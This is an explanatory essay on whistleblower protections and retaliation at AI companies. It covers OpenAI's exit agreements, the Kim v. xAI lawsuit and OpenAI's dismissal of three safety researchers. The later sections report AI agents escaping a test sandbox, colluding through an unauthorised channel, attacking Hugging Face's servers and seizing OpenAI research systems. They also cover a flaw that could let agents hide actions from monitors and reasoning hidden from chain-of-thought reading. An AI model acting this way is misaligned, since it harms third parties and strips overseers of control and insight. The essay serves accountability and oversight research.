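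The fourth principle met the strongest resistance. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later led its Mission Alignment team, supported some protection for whistleblowers but thought this principle would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He thought product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would learn less about coming launches. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply shows that people will tolerate an internal objector, but Achiam was worried about disclosure outside the company.

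The letter accepted that people should reveal no more than necessary, and that they should first use an anonymous reporting process if an adequate one existed. But an employee would still have to judge whether that process had failed, and someone who has just lost an argument may be too quick to decide that it has.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, offered a partial answer in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separated trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Under this distinction, an employee could reveal that managers had cut testing from a month to a week, because competitors would gain nothing useful from knowing it. The distinction works less well for a method of getting weapons advice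 out of a model, which might not help competitors but could still be dangerous to publish.

Companies have adopted the first principle more fully than the others. OpenAI dropped its standard ban on criticism and promised not to take vested equity. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But Google DeepMind has used a lifetime ban on criticism. OpenAI's hotline and Anthropic's anonymous process for reporting breaches of its safety policy meet part of the second principle, but reports made through either go to the company itself.

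Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company supports open criticism. Evan Hubinger's public agreement with Jacob Coxon in September 2026 suggests that senior researchers at Anthropic can speak quite freely, though a junior employee might not feel as safe. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for breaching its rules on sensitive information, so it evidently still treats unauthorised disclosure as grounds for dismissal.

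### The complaint to the SEC

A month after the letter, a complaint about the same agreements became public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, even if the company never does so.

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed the complaint in June 2024, and their lawyers sent a letter to the SEC's chair on July 1, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC (Whistleblower Network News), and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said OpenAI made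 staff waive any right to a whistleblower award (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024)). The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case, so such a waiver would remove a strong incentive to report.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. A company can still be liable after it corrects the wording. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to amend it. In January 2024 the bank J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with its clients.

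The complaint has had no known result, and the SEC has not publicly announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements by August 15, 2024 (Grassley, 2024).

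Even a penalty would have done little to protect most of the warnings discussed in the "Right to Warn" letter, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication about securities violations, such as lying to investors.

### Silence clauses in US labour law

US labour law also limits what an employer may put in an exit agreement. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act lets employees act together to improve their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board struck down severance agreements that barred employees from discussing the terms with anyone and from making harmful statements about the employer, with no time limit (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights*). An employer breaks the law by offering such terms, even if the employee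 never signs (Thompson Coburn (2026)).

OpenAI was still using its lifetime ban more than a year later, and the ban looks at least as broad as the one in that case. But the ruling doesn't cover supervisors, which probably excludes team leaders such as Jan Leike, and the speech it protects is about working conditions. A researcher who says that long hours are making the testing team ill is fairly clearly protected by Section 7. Her protection is much more doubtful if she says that the finished model could help someone build a weapon, because that is a danger to the public.

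The ruling may not last. The board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on it in February 2025. The board applied the ruling again in April 2026, but only because it lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent (Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026)). A third Republican member joined in August. That month the general counsel, Crystal Carey, confirmed she had asked the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the *Valley Radiology* case (National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026)).

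The board had apparently not done so by late November, so the ruling still applies. However, the general counsel can decline to prosecute a complaint, and nobody can appeal that decision (The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026)). An employee with a valid complaint could therefore find that no official will enforce the law.

### Why publicity worked faster than the law

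OpenAI used some version of these terms for years and dropped them within a week of Piper's article. The law had done little because it depended on someone coming forward. The labour board acts only when someone files a charge, normally within six months of the alleged violation. A lawsuit would have required a former employee to risk a fortune to find out whether the clause was valid. Most people who left had signed, and the agreement forbade them to mention it, so each departing employee had to decide whether to sign without knowing what others had done.

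The article ended that isolation and alarmed the people still at the company. Every employee with vested equity would leave one day, and they now knew what the exit papers might contain. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI. Angry staff could start looking for other jobs that week, or threaten to leave together as they had in November 2023, whereas an agency investigation might have led to a fine some years later.

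OpenAI also gave up very little. By its own account it had never taken anyone's vested equity, so the clause was useful only as a threat. Once the threat was public, carrying it out would have confirmed the worst reading of the documents. Kwon's account suggests OpenAI was already correcting the problem, in which case the article sped that up. But one of the emails refusing more time dates from that same spring, and OpenAI announced the release of former staff only after the story appeared.

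Publicity is unlikely to work as well against ordinary confidentiality agreements. Staff had a personal reason to object to losing money they had earned, but many also want their company to keep its research secret from competitors. Publicity also does not prevent a company from bringing back similar terms under another name, whereas the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make waivers of its protections unenforceable. The public learned of OpenAI's terms partly because Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about $1.7 million.

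## Proving retaliation in the lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer whom Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed in September 2025, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on June 9, 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him for warning about the safety of its chatbot, Grok. His case depends mainly on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, and on section 1102.6, which sets out what each side has to prove.

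### Kim's allegations

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built software for collecting training data and evaluating models. That December xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's lawyers filed, he then spent nine months raising concerns about Grok, often alongside Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. No court has tested these claims. He dates the main warnings as follows:

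| When | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI was giving safety too few people and resources | Hendrycks, Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks, Ba |
| Summer 2025 | Grok was biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
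| August 2025 | A written report found that Grok discriminated against some racial groups | The legal department, Ba and others |
| September 12, 2025 | An update on the safety project | Musk |

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had given the model to counter a supposed political bias. He moved to the safety team full-time that month.

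Kim and Hendrycks planned to present their findings to xAI's leaders in the week of September 15. Kim alleges that Ba took him to an interview room that Monday evening, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that the decision had no basis. Hendrycks argued with Ba again later and told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason. Kim asked Musk to reinstate him and got no reply.

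Kim portrays Ba as openly hostile to safety work and quotes him as saying that "AI will kill us all anyway". He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. In Kim's account, Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and Ba ignored those instructions. Kim does not accuse Musk of wanting him gone, and he has no legal need to, because xAI can be liable for a manager's decision whatever its owner wanted.

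Neither company responded when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba had left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto. Bellan (2026), in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, mentioned asking him for comment but reported no reply. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a formal answer, a ruling or a settlement. The only explanation of the dismissal from xAI's side is therefore the one Kim attributes to Ba. Kim sued three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares, and xAI may argue that he wanted leverage. However, the timing of a lawsuit is weak evidence about a dismissal nine months earlier.

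### The burden of proof

The leading case on these rules was brought by Lawson, a sales representative who sold PPG paint to home improvement stores in Southern California. According to JD Supra's summary, he said PPG fired him for complaining about an order to alter the tint of certain paints, which would spare PPG from buying back cans that were not selling. PPG blamed his performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG under an older test, which required Lawson to show that the company's stated reason was a pretext.

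In January 2022 the California Supreme Court rejected that test for claims under section 1102.5. Justice Kruger, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained that section 1102.6 had contained its own test since 2003. Applied to a dismissal, a claim now has these steps:

1. The employee must have had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation of a statute or rule.
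2. The employee must have reported it to someone whom section 1102.5 covers, or the employer must have believed that the employee might do so.
3. The employee must show that retaliation for this was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal.
4. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

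Clear and convincing evidence means that something is highly probable, whereas the employee only has to show that it is more likely than not (AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* explains the difference). Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that Kim's warnings contributed to his dismissal, and a 60% chance that Ba would have fired him anyway because the project was going badly. Kim wins, because 60% is enough for his part of the case but falls short of the high probability that xAI has to show, although the law sets no exact figure. Under the older test he could have lost, because the project's problems might have been a real reason for firing him.

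This rule largely solves the problem of mixed motives. Proskauer's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022) predicted that employers would find it harder to get such cases dismissed before trial.

### Which laws Kim thought xAI was breaking

Section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations, and California's law for AI whistleblowers took effect after Kim's dismissal. He therefore has to connect his concerns to older laws written without chatbots in mind.

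Kim cites a federal law against distributing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction in connection with his warnings about weapons. The law applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to use the instructions in a violent crime, and xAI would rarely know what a particular user intended. Kim's complaint also refers to users whose intentions xAI "had reason to know", which is broader than the wording of the law. His warning in January 2025 was also about something Grok might do, rather than something it had done.

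For racial bias, he cites a section of the California Government Code under which nobody "should" face discrimination in the design or use of AI systems. The section is closer to a statement of policy than to a rule a company can break. It may better support the lawsuit's separate claim that the dismissal violated public policy.

Kim also relies on consumer protection law. He says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. This looks like his best argument, since these laws clearly apply to private companies and his own research found bias in a product already on sale. But he would need to identify what xAI told consumers, and a jury would want to know whether he saw this as a legal problem in 2025 or only after hiring lawyers.

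A reasonable mistake about these laws would not defeat his claim. Horvitz & Levy describe a California case in which an employee complained about unequal pay, wrongly believing that the state's Equal Pay Act covered it. The appeals court held that section 1102.5 could still protect the complaint.

Messages from the time would be the best evidence. One message warning Ba that customers could sue over Grok's bias would help Kim more than several warning that the model was unsafe. Kim's August report to the legal department is a likely place to find such a warning, because employees usually write to company lawyers about legal problems. xAI might try to keep the report out of court, since what employees tell their company's lawyers in order to get legal advice is generally confidential by law.

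The allegation about EU testing would be serious if true, but it helps Kim only indirectly, as evidence of Ba's attitude. Section 1102.5 does not cover violations of European law, and Kim does not claim to have reported the incident himself. He does not name the EU rule, but the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, which fits his dates. Anything xAI sent to European officials, and any messages in which Musk overruled Ba, would show whether the incident happened as Kim describes it.

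### Who received the warnings

If Kim made the reports, he can easily show that some of them went to the right people. Ba was his manager, Musk ran the company and Lily Lim headed its legal department. xAI could more plausibly dispute whether reports to Hendrycks count, since a safety adviser may be neither a superior nor a colleague with the authority that section 1102.5 requires. This probably matters little, because Kim says he raised the same concerns with Ba.

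CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* explains that section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes that the person may disclose a violation. If Ba dismissed Kim to prevent his presentation, it doesn't matter that Kim never gave it. Calendar invitations and messages could show whether Ba knew about the presentation and what he expected it to contain.

### Whether the warnings contributed to the dismissal

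Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code has created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected act. It also covers reports that section 1102.5 protects, which is presumably one reason Kim sued under both. The 90 days before September 15, 2025 go back to June 17, so they include the July warning, the August report and the meeting with Musk, but not the warnings from December and January. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason for the punishment.

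xAI could point out that Ba had heard Kim's complaints for nine months without firing him, and that Kim had moved to the safety team only in July. If Ba wanted to punish him for talking about safety, why did he wait? Kim's explanation is that he was about to take his findings to the company's leaders.

His account suggests another possible trigger. On Friday, September 12, Musk told Kim that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models. Ba dismissed Kim the following Monday. If Ba learned of that conversation, he might have resented it. Firing Kim for reporting problems to Musk would be retaliation, but firing him out of personal dislike would not. Messages between Ba and the human resources staff from that weekend would be valuable to both sides.

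Kim also claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Under the contributing-factor test, he could still win if xAI had both this financial motive and a retaliatory one.

Hendrycks may be the most important witness. He could testify about what Ba told him on the night of the dismissal, which could matter because juries often distrust an employer whose reasons keep changing. But he worked on the disputed project with Kim, and he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that announced Kim's appointment as its president the week before the lawsuit. xAI's lawyers would certainly ask about that connection. They might also use a post that Kim published in October 2025, which began "September was my last month at xAI!" and praised the tools his team had built. The post doesn't prove much, because people often announce a departure cheerfully to help find another job.

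### What xAI would have to prove

If Kim gets this far, xAI needs evidence that it would have dismissed him even if he had not raised the warnings. It could use poor performance reviews from before the summer, missed deadlines, or examples of other employees whom Ba had fired over similar projects. Kim's promotion in December 2024 shows that xAI valued his work then, but his performance could have declined later.

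To defeat a retaliation claim that has otherwise succeeded, xAI must prove that it had a legitimate reason for its decision and would have acted on it. At-will employment is not an adequate defence at this step, and neither is a reason found afterwards that would have justified the decision.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. She had also raised concerns about child safety, as Sayidali and colleagues note. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination, an allegation she told the Wall Street Journal was "absolutely false".

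If she brought a claim under section 1102.5, her concerns about children might be easier to connect to existing law than Kim's concerns about weapons. Sexual images of children are illegal, so warning that the company's filters would let them through is close to reporting a violation, while arguing that erotic chatbots are bad for lonely adults is not.

OpenAI's stated reason is also more specific than the one Kim attributes to Ba. Sex discrimination at work is illegal, and an employer must take a complaint about it seriously, even when the accused is a whistleblower. But OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired Beiermeister over the complaint, which is harder than proving that someone made one.

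The complaint would support OpenAI if it was made before she opposed adult mode, and would support her if managers encouraged it afterwards. Its date is not public.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to repeat prejudices from their training data. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise how Google treated women and minorities.

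Google replied in December that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing the email to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper too late for the usual review and that it ignored relevant research. Thousands of Google employees and outside supporters signed a letter of protest. Google investigated the episode and changed some of its procedures in early 2021 but did not publish its findings.

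A court would first have had to decide whether her message was a resignation, since offering to leave later, on certain conditions, is not obviously the same as leaving at once. She would then have faced the same difficulty as Kim, because a paper about the general risks of language models does not report a violation of law. Her email was less well known than the paper but probably a better basis for a claim, since it alleged unequal treatment at work, and there are laws against that.

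### Arbitration and settlement

Kim's lawsuit may never produce a public judgment either. Many US employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, not a court, will decide any later dispute. If a former employee sues anyway, the employer can ask the court to enforce the agreement. According to *Defeating motions to compel arbitration* (McGinty, 2026), such requests are common in employment cases, and if one succeeds, no jury hears the claim. Employers can make these requests early in a case. In one California lawsuit that included a claim under section 1102.5, the employer asked for arbitration on April 4, 2025, two days after filing its answer (Hernandez, 2025, *Tentative Ruling*).

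The arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law, including the employer's burden under section 1102.6. But the hearing is private, the employee may get fewer of the company's documents, and a court can seldom correct the arbitrator's mistakes. The decision also sets no precedent for other employees. Arbitration is often faster than a trial, though, and California makes the employer pay most of the extra costs. An employee who wants to keep a dismissal private may prefer it.

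Another case against SpaceX shows that the subject of a complaint can matter a lot. In June 2022 eight engineers helped write an open letter that criticised Musk's sexual posts on Twitter. SpaceX fired four of them the next day and the other four within weeks. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the letter had made employees feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied", according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. The engineers sued for harassment and retaliation in 2024. SpaceX denies their allegations (UNN's *Harassment, sexist remarks and unlawful dismissal*).

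All eight had signed arbitration agreements, but a 2022 federal law lets people avoid such agreements in disputes about sexual harassment. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the law covered the engineers' case. It held that the engineers did not first have to show that their harassment claims could survive a motion to dismiss, and that their retaliation claims could stay in court because they were connected to the alleged harassment (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit*). The dissenting judge, Eric Tung, warned that employees could now escape arbitration by using "the magic words". The two sides had spent more than two years disputing where the case should be heard, and no court had yet decided whether SpaceX broke the law.

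Kim would probably not qualify for that exception. His complaint mentions that people later used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, but he does not allege sexual harassment at work or say that xAI fired him for opposing it. Whether he signed an arbitration agreement is not public. If he did, xAI could ask the court to enforce it, and the complaint might be the last detailed public account of the dispute.

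The parties can settle a case at any stage and often agree to keep the terms secret. An employee may reasonably prefer a guaranteed payment to years of litigation, and settling spares the employer from handing over internal messages or having its executives testify. California restricts secrecy in settlements of workplace harassment and discrimination claims, but those restrictions do not clearly cover retaliation over the safety of an AI model. xAI could therefore pay Kim to stop discussing why it fired him, though his complaint would normally remain in the court's public file.

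## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack, some of them escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot". The company let outsiders investigate part of the episode. Within three months it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with the outside investigators.

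### METR's investigation

Three researchers from AI safety nonprofits, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

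OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and the period ended on July 13. They therefore did not look at the following week, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. They also could not assess how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Outsiders have only OpenAI's explanation of why the early sign was not pursued further.

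The investigators began with two days on site and about 285 records of individual agents' actions. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a wider set of records, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The records were too long to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents analyse most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

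OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. The investigators said they had marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

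### The argument about model designs

Korbak and Balesni had led the writing of a 2025 paper about chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. Wang was a co-author. People can read these notes to spot when a model is planning something it should not, and OpenAI's staff used them to reconstruct the July attack. The paper argued that developers should preserve this ability, which would weaken if models did more of their reasoning internally and left less to read.

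That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would do this, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and he had removed the company's secrets.

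Greenblatt was also the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, so he was reading OpenAI's records while campaigning against certain designs. The company's managers disagreed with Korbak about how much the investigators should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from them, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

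Wang was concerned about the speed of development. According to the three researchers' letter, she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced work until safety research catches up. She had also signed the July statement that used the term.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he worried about setting off a race to build models that no one can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was looking for the source of the leak.

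The security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set their chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. In a post that The Indian Express reproduced, Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

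The researchers made their case public on October 8, in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep working with outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also wrote that their dismissal had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with them about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was.

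### The two accounts compared

Both sides say that OpenAI investigated before the dismissals and that using Signal counted against at least some of the researchers. They disagree about nearly everything that would show whether the dismissals were retaliation.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They spoke out about safety or worked with outsiders, and the stated reasons are a pretext | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, each more than once | The rules and the findings of the investigation |
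| Did they reveal secrets? | All three deny it | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in the work with METR | What the information was and who received it |
| Was Korbak's contact with METR improper? | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal for such contact | The messages |
| Did Balesni have permission to share his proposal? | Yes, and he removed secrets first | No public answer | The authorisation and the version he sent |
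| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened an executive's email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem | What the problem was |

The disagreement about Korbak may be narrower than it looks. He told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to his dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He could be right that talking to METR was his job even if OpenAI is right that he should not have done it on Signal. What he wrote would then matter. Explaining how to read the logs of the July attack would be part of the investigation, but telling the same person how Astra reasons might reveal one of OpenAI's most valuable secrets.

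OpenAI calls the rules clear, but the researchers wrote in their letter that staff were working out procedures as the investigation went along, according to Financial Express. OpenAI may have had a clear old rule against sharing designs but no settled rule about how to talk to investigators it had invited in. An employee could then easily break the rule against sharing designs while trying to cooperate with the investigators.

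Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of leakers in the industry use them and 50% of everyone else does too. If investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that someone leaked, finding such messages should raise that only to about 15%. Korbak called using them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But they also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent person, and a company that has to investigate leaks can reasonably forbid them for work. OpenAI said that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

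Wang's case fits neither explanation well. OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before, but it did not, and the inbox stayed mixed with her own on her phone. By her account, this looks like a minor accident. But OpenAI told the Journal that it did not object to the access, so it must have objected to something else, perhaps what she did with the information. She says she shared it with no one. She also had no reported role in METR's investigation, so if OpenAI was punishing people for helping METR, it is unclear why it chose her.

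The sequence of events partly supports OpenAI. Its leaders had let Balesni argue for his proposal for weeks, and he lost his job only after a leak inquiry that began with a news article. But an inquiry with a genuine cause can still give managers an opportunity to remove people they find troublesome. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI agreed with that warning in principle, but that does not rule out his explanation, because a company can agree that monitoring is important and still be unwilling to give up a profitable design.

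How OpenAI treated the other employees whom the security team questioned would be better evidence. If some of them had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. If it had also dismissed people who never discussed safety, the researchers' case would be weaker. As of early December 2026, neither side had published evidence on this, and there was no public report of a lawsuit. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ.

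### Why assessors want the secrets that rivals want

An assessor often cannot interpret a test without knowing something about the model's design. Suppose METR searches a model's working notes from 1,000 tasks for signs that the model plans to hide its mistakes, and finds none. This is reassuring if the model writes down most of its reasoning, but it means very little if a new design lets the model do most of its reasoning internally.

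A competitor would value the same information because it would show how the technique works and, perhaps more usefully, that the technique is worth trying. In 2024, William Saunders distinguished trade secrets from confidential information that is of no use to competitors. That distinction does not help here, because the dangerous feature is itself the trade secret.

Companies also worry that assessors will carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. People in this field often change jobs, as Jan Leike did when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks. Most assessors may be careful about confidentiality, but they cannot forget what they have learned.

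Assessors can answer part of the question by testing the model, without the company revealing its design. They can give the model hard problems, forbid it to write notes, and count how many it still solves. If it solves most of them, it can do a lot of reasoning that its notes would not show. This test measures the problem in the current model, but not whether the company's next design will make it worse. Someone outside the company's management has to see the plans to judge that.

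### The terms assessors have received since

OpenAI ran a second exercise with METR and Redwood between July 21 and August 11, this time to test its system for monitoring agents. The two researchers, one from each nonprofit, found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public.

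On October 15, two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessment staff (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic compared this to large banks, where regulators keep permanent inspectors (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). No other assessor has this much access to Anthropic. Assessors on the lowest access tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

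On November 16, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The following table compares the terms of four of the arrangements.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | What the company may remove from a published report | What the assessors may reveal about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers for six days | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Agreed descriptions and a general statement |
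| OpenAI: test of the monitoring system | Two researchers over three weeks, accompanied on site | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Anthropic: METR's access from October | Six researchers with access close to an employee's | Customer data, legally privileged material and some design details | What kind of material Anthropic removed and whether they think it was justified |
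| OpenAI: Apollo Research's assessment | Six researchers for four months | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are more generous on paper, but they exclude model architectures, the internal designs that caused the trouble at OpenAI. The company told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including this one. An assessor at Anthropic could therefore discover that a model's notes had become less informative without learning why.

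Redactions can also make a report hard to check. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, under terms that let the company remove any non-public information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

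METR could also publish a disagreement despite the redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The redaction rights still left readers relying on METR's judgement.

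OpenAI's November terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised on September 12. METR's work on misbehaviour covers only OpenAI's largest training run so far, and OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this looked like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

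The rules on conversations matter most for anyone in Korbak's position. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for two days, Apollo cannot publish this unless it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn that the missing information concerned a monitor.

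Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. It also linked the programme to commitments it had made in an agreement with the White House. The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

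After his dismissal, Korbak feared that OpenAI would use it as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company has instead signed METR up for more work, though on tighter terms than Altman's promise implied. The tighter terms may be unrelated to the dismissals, since Glaese had wanted to keep intellectual property from outside investigators well before the leak.

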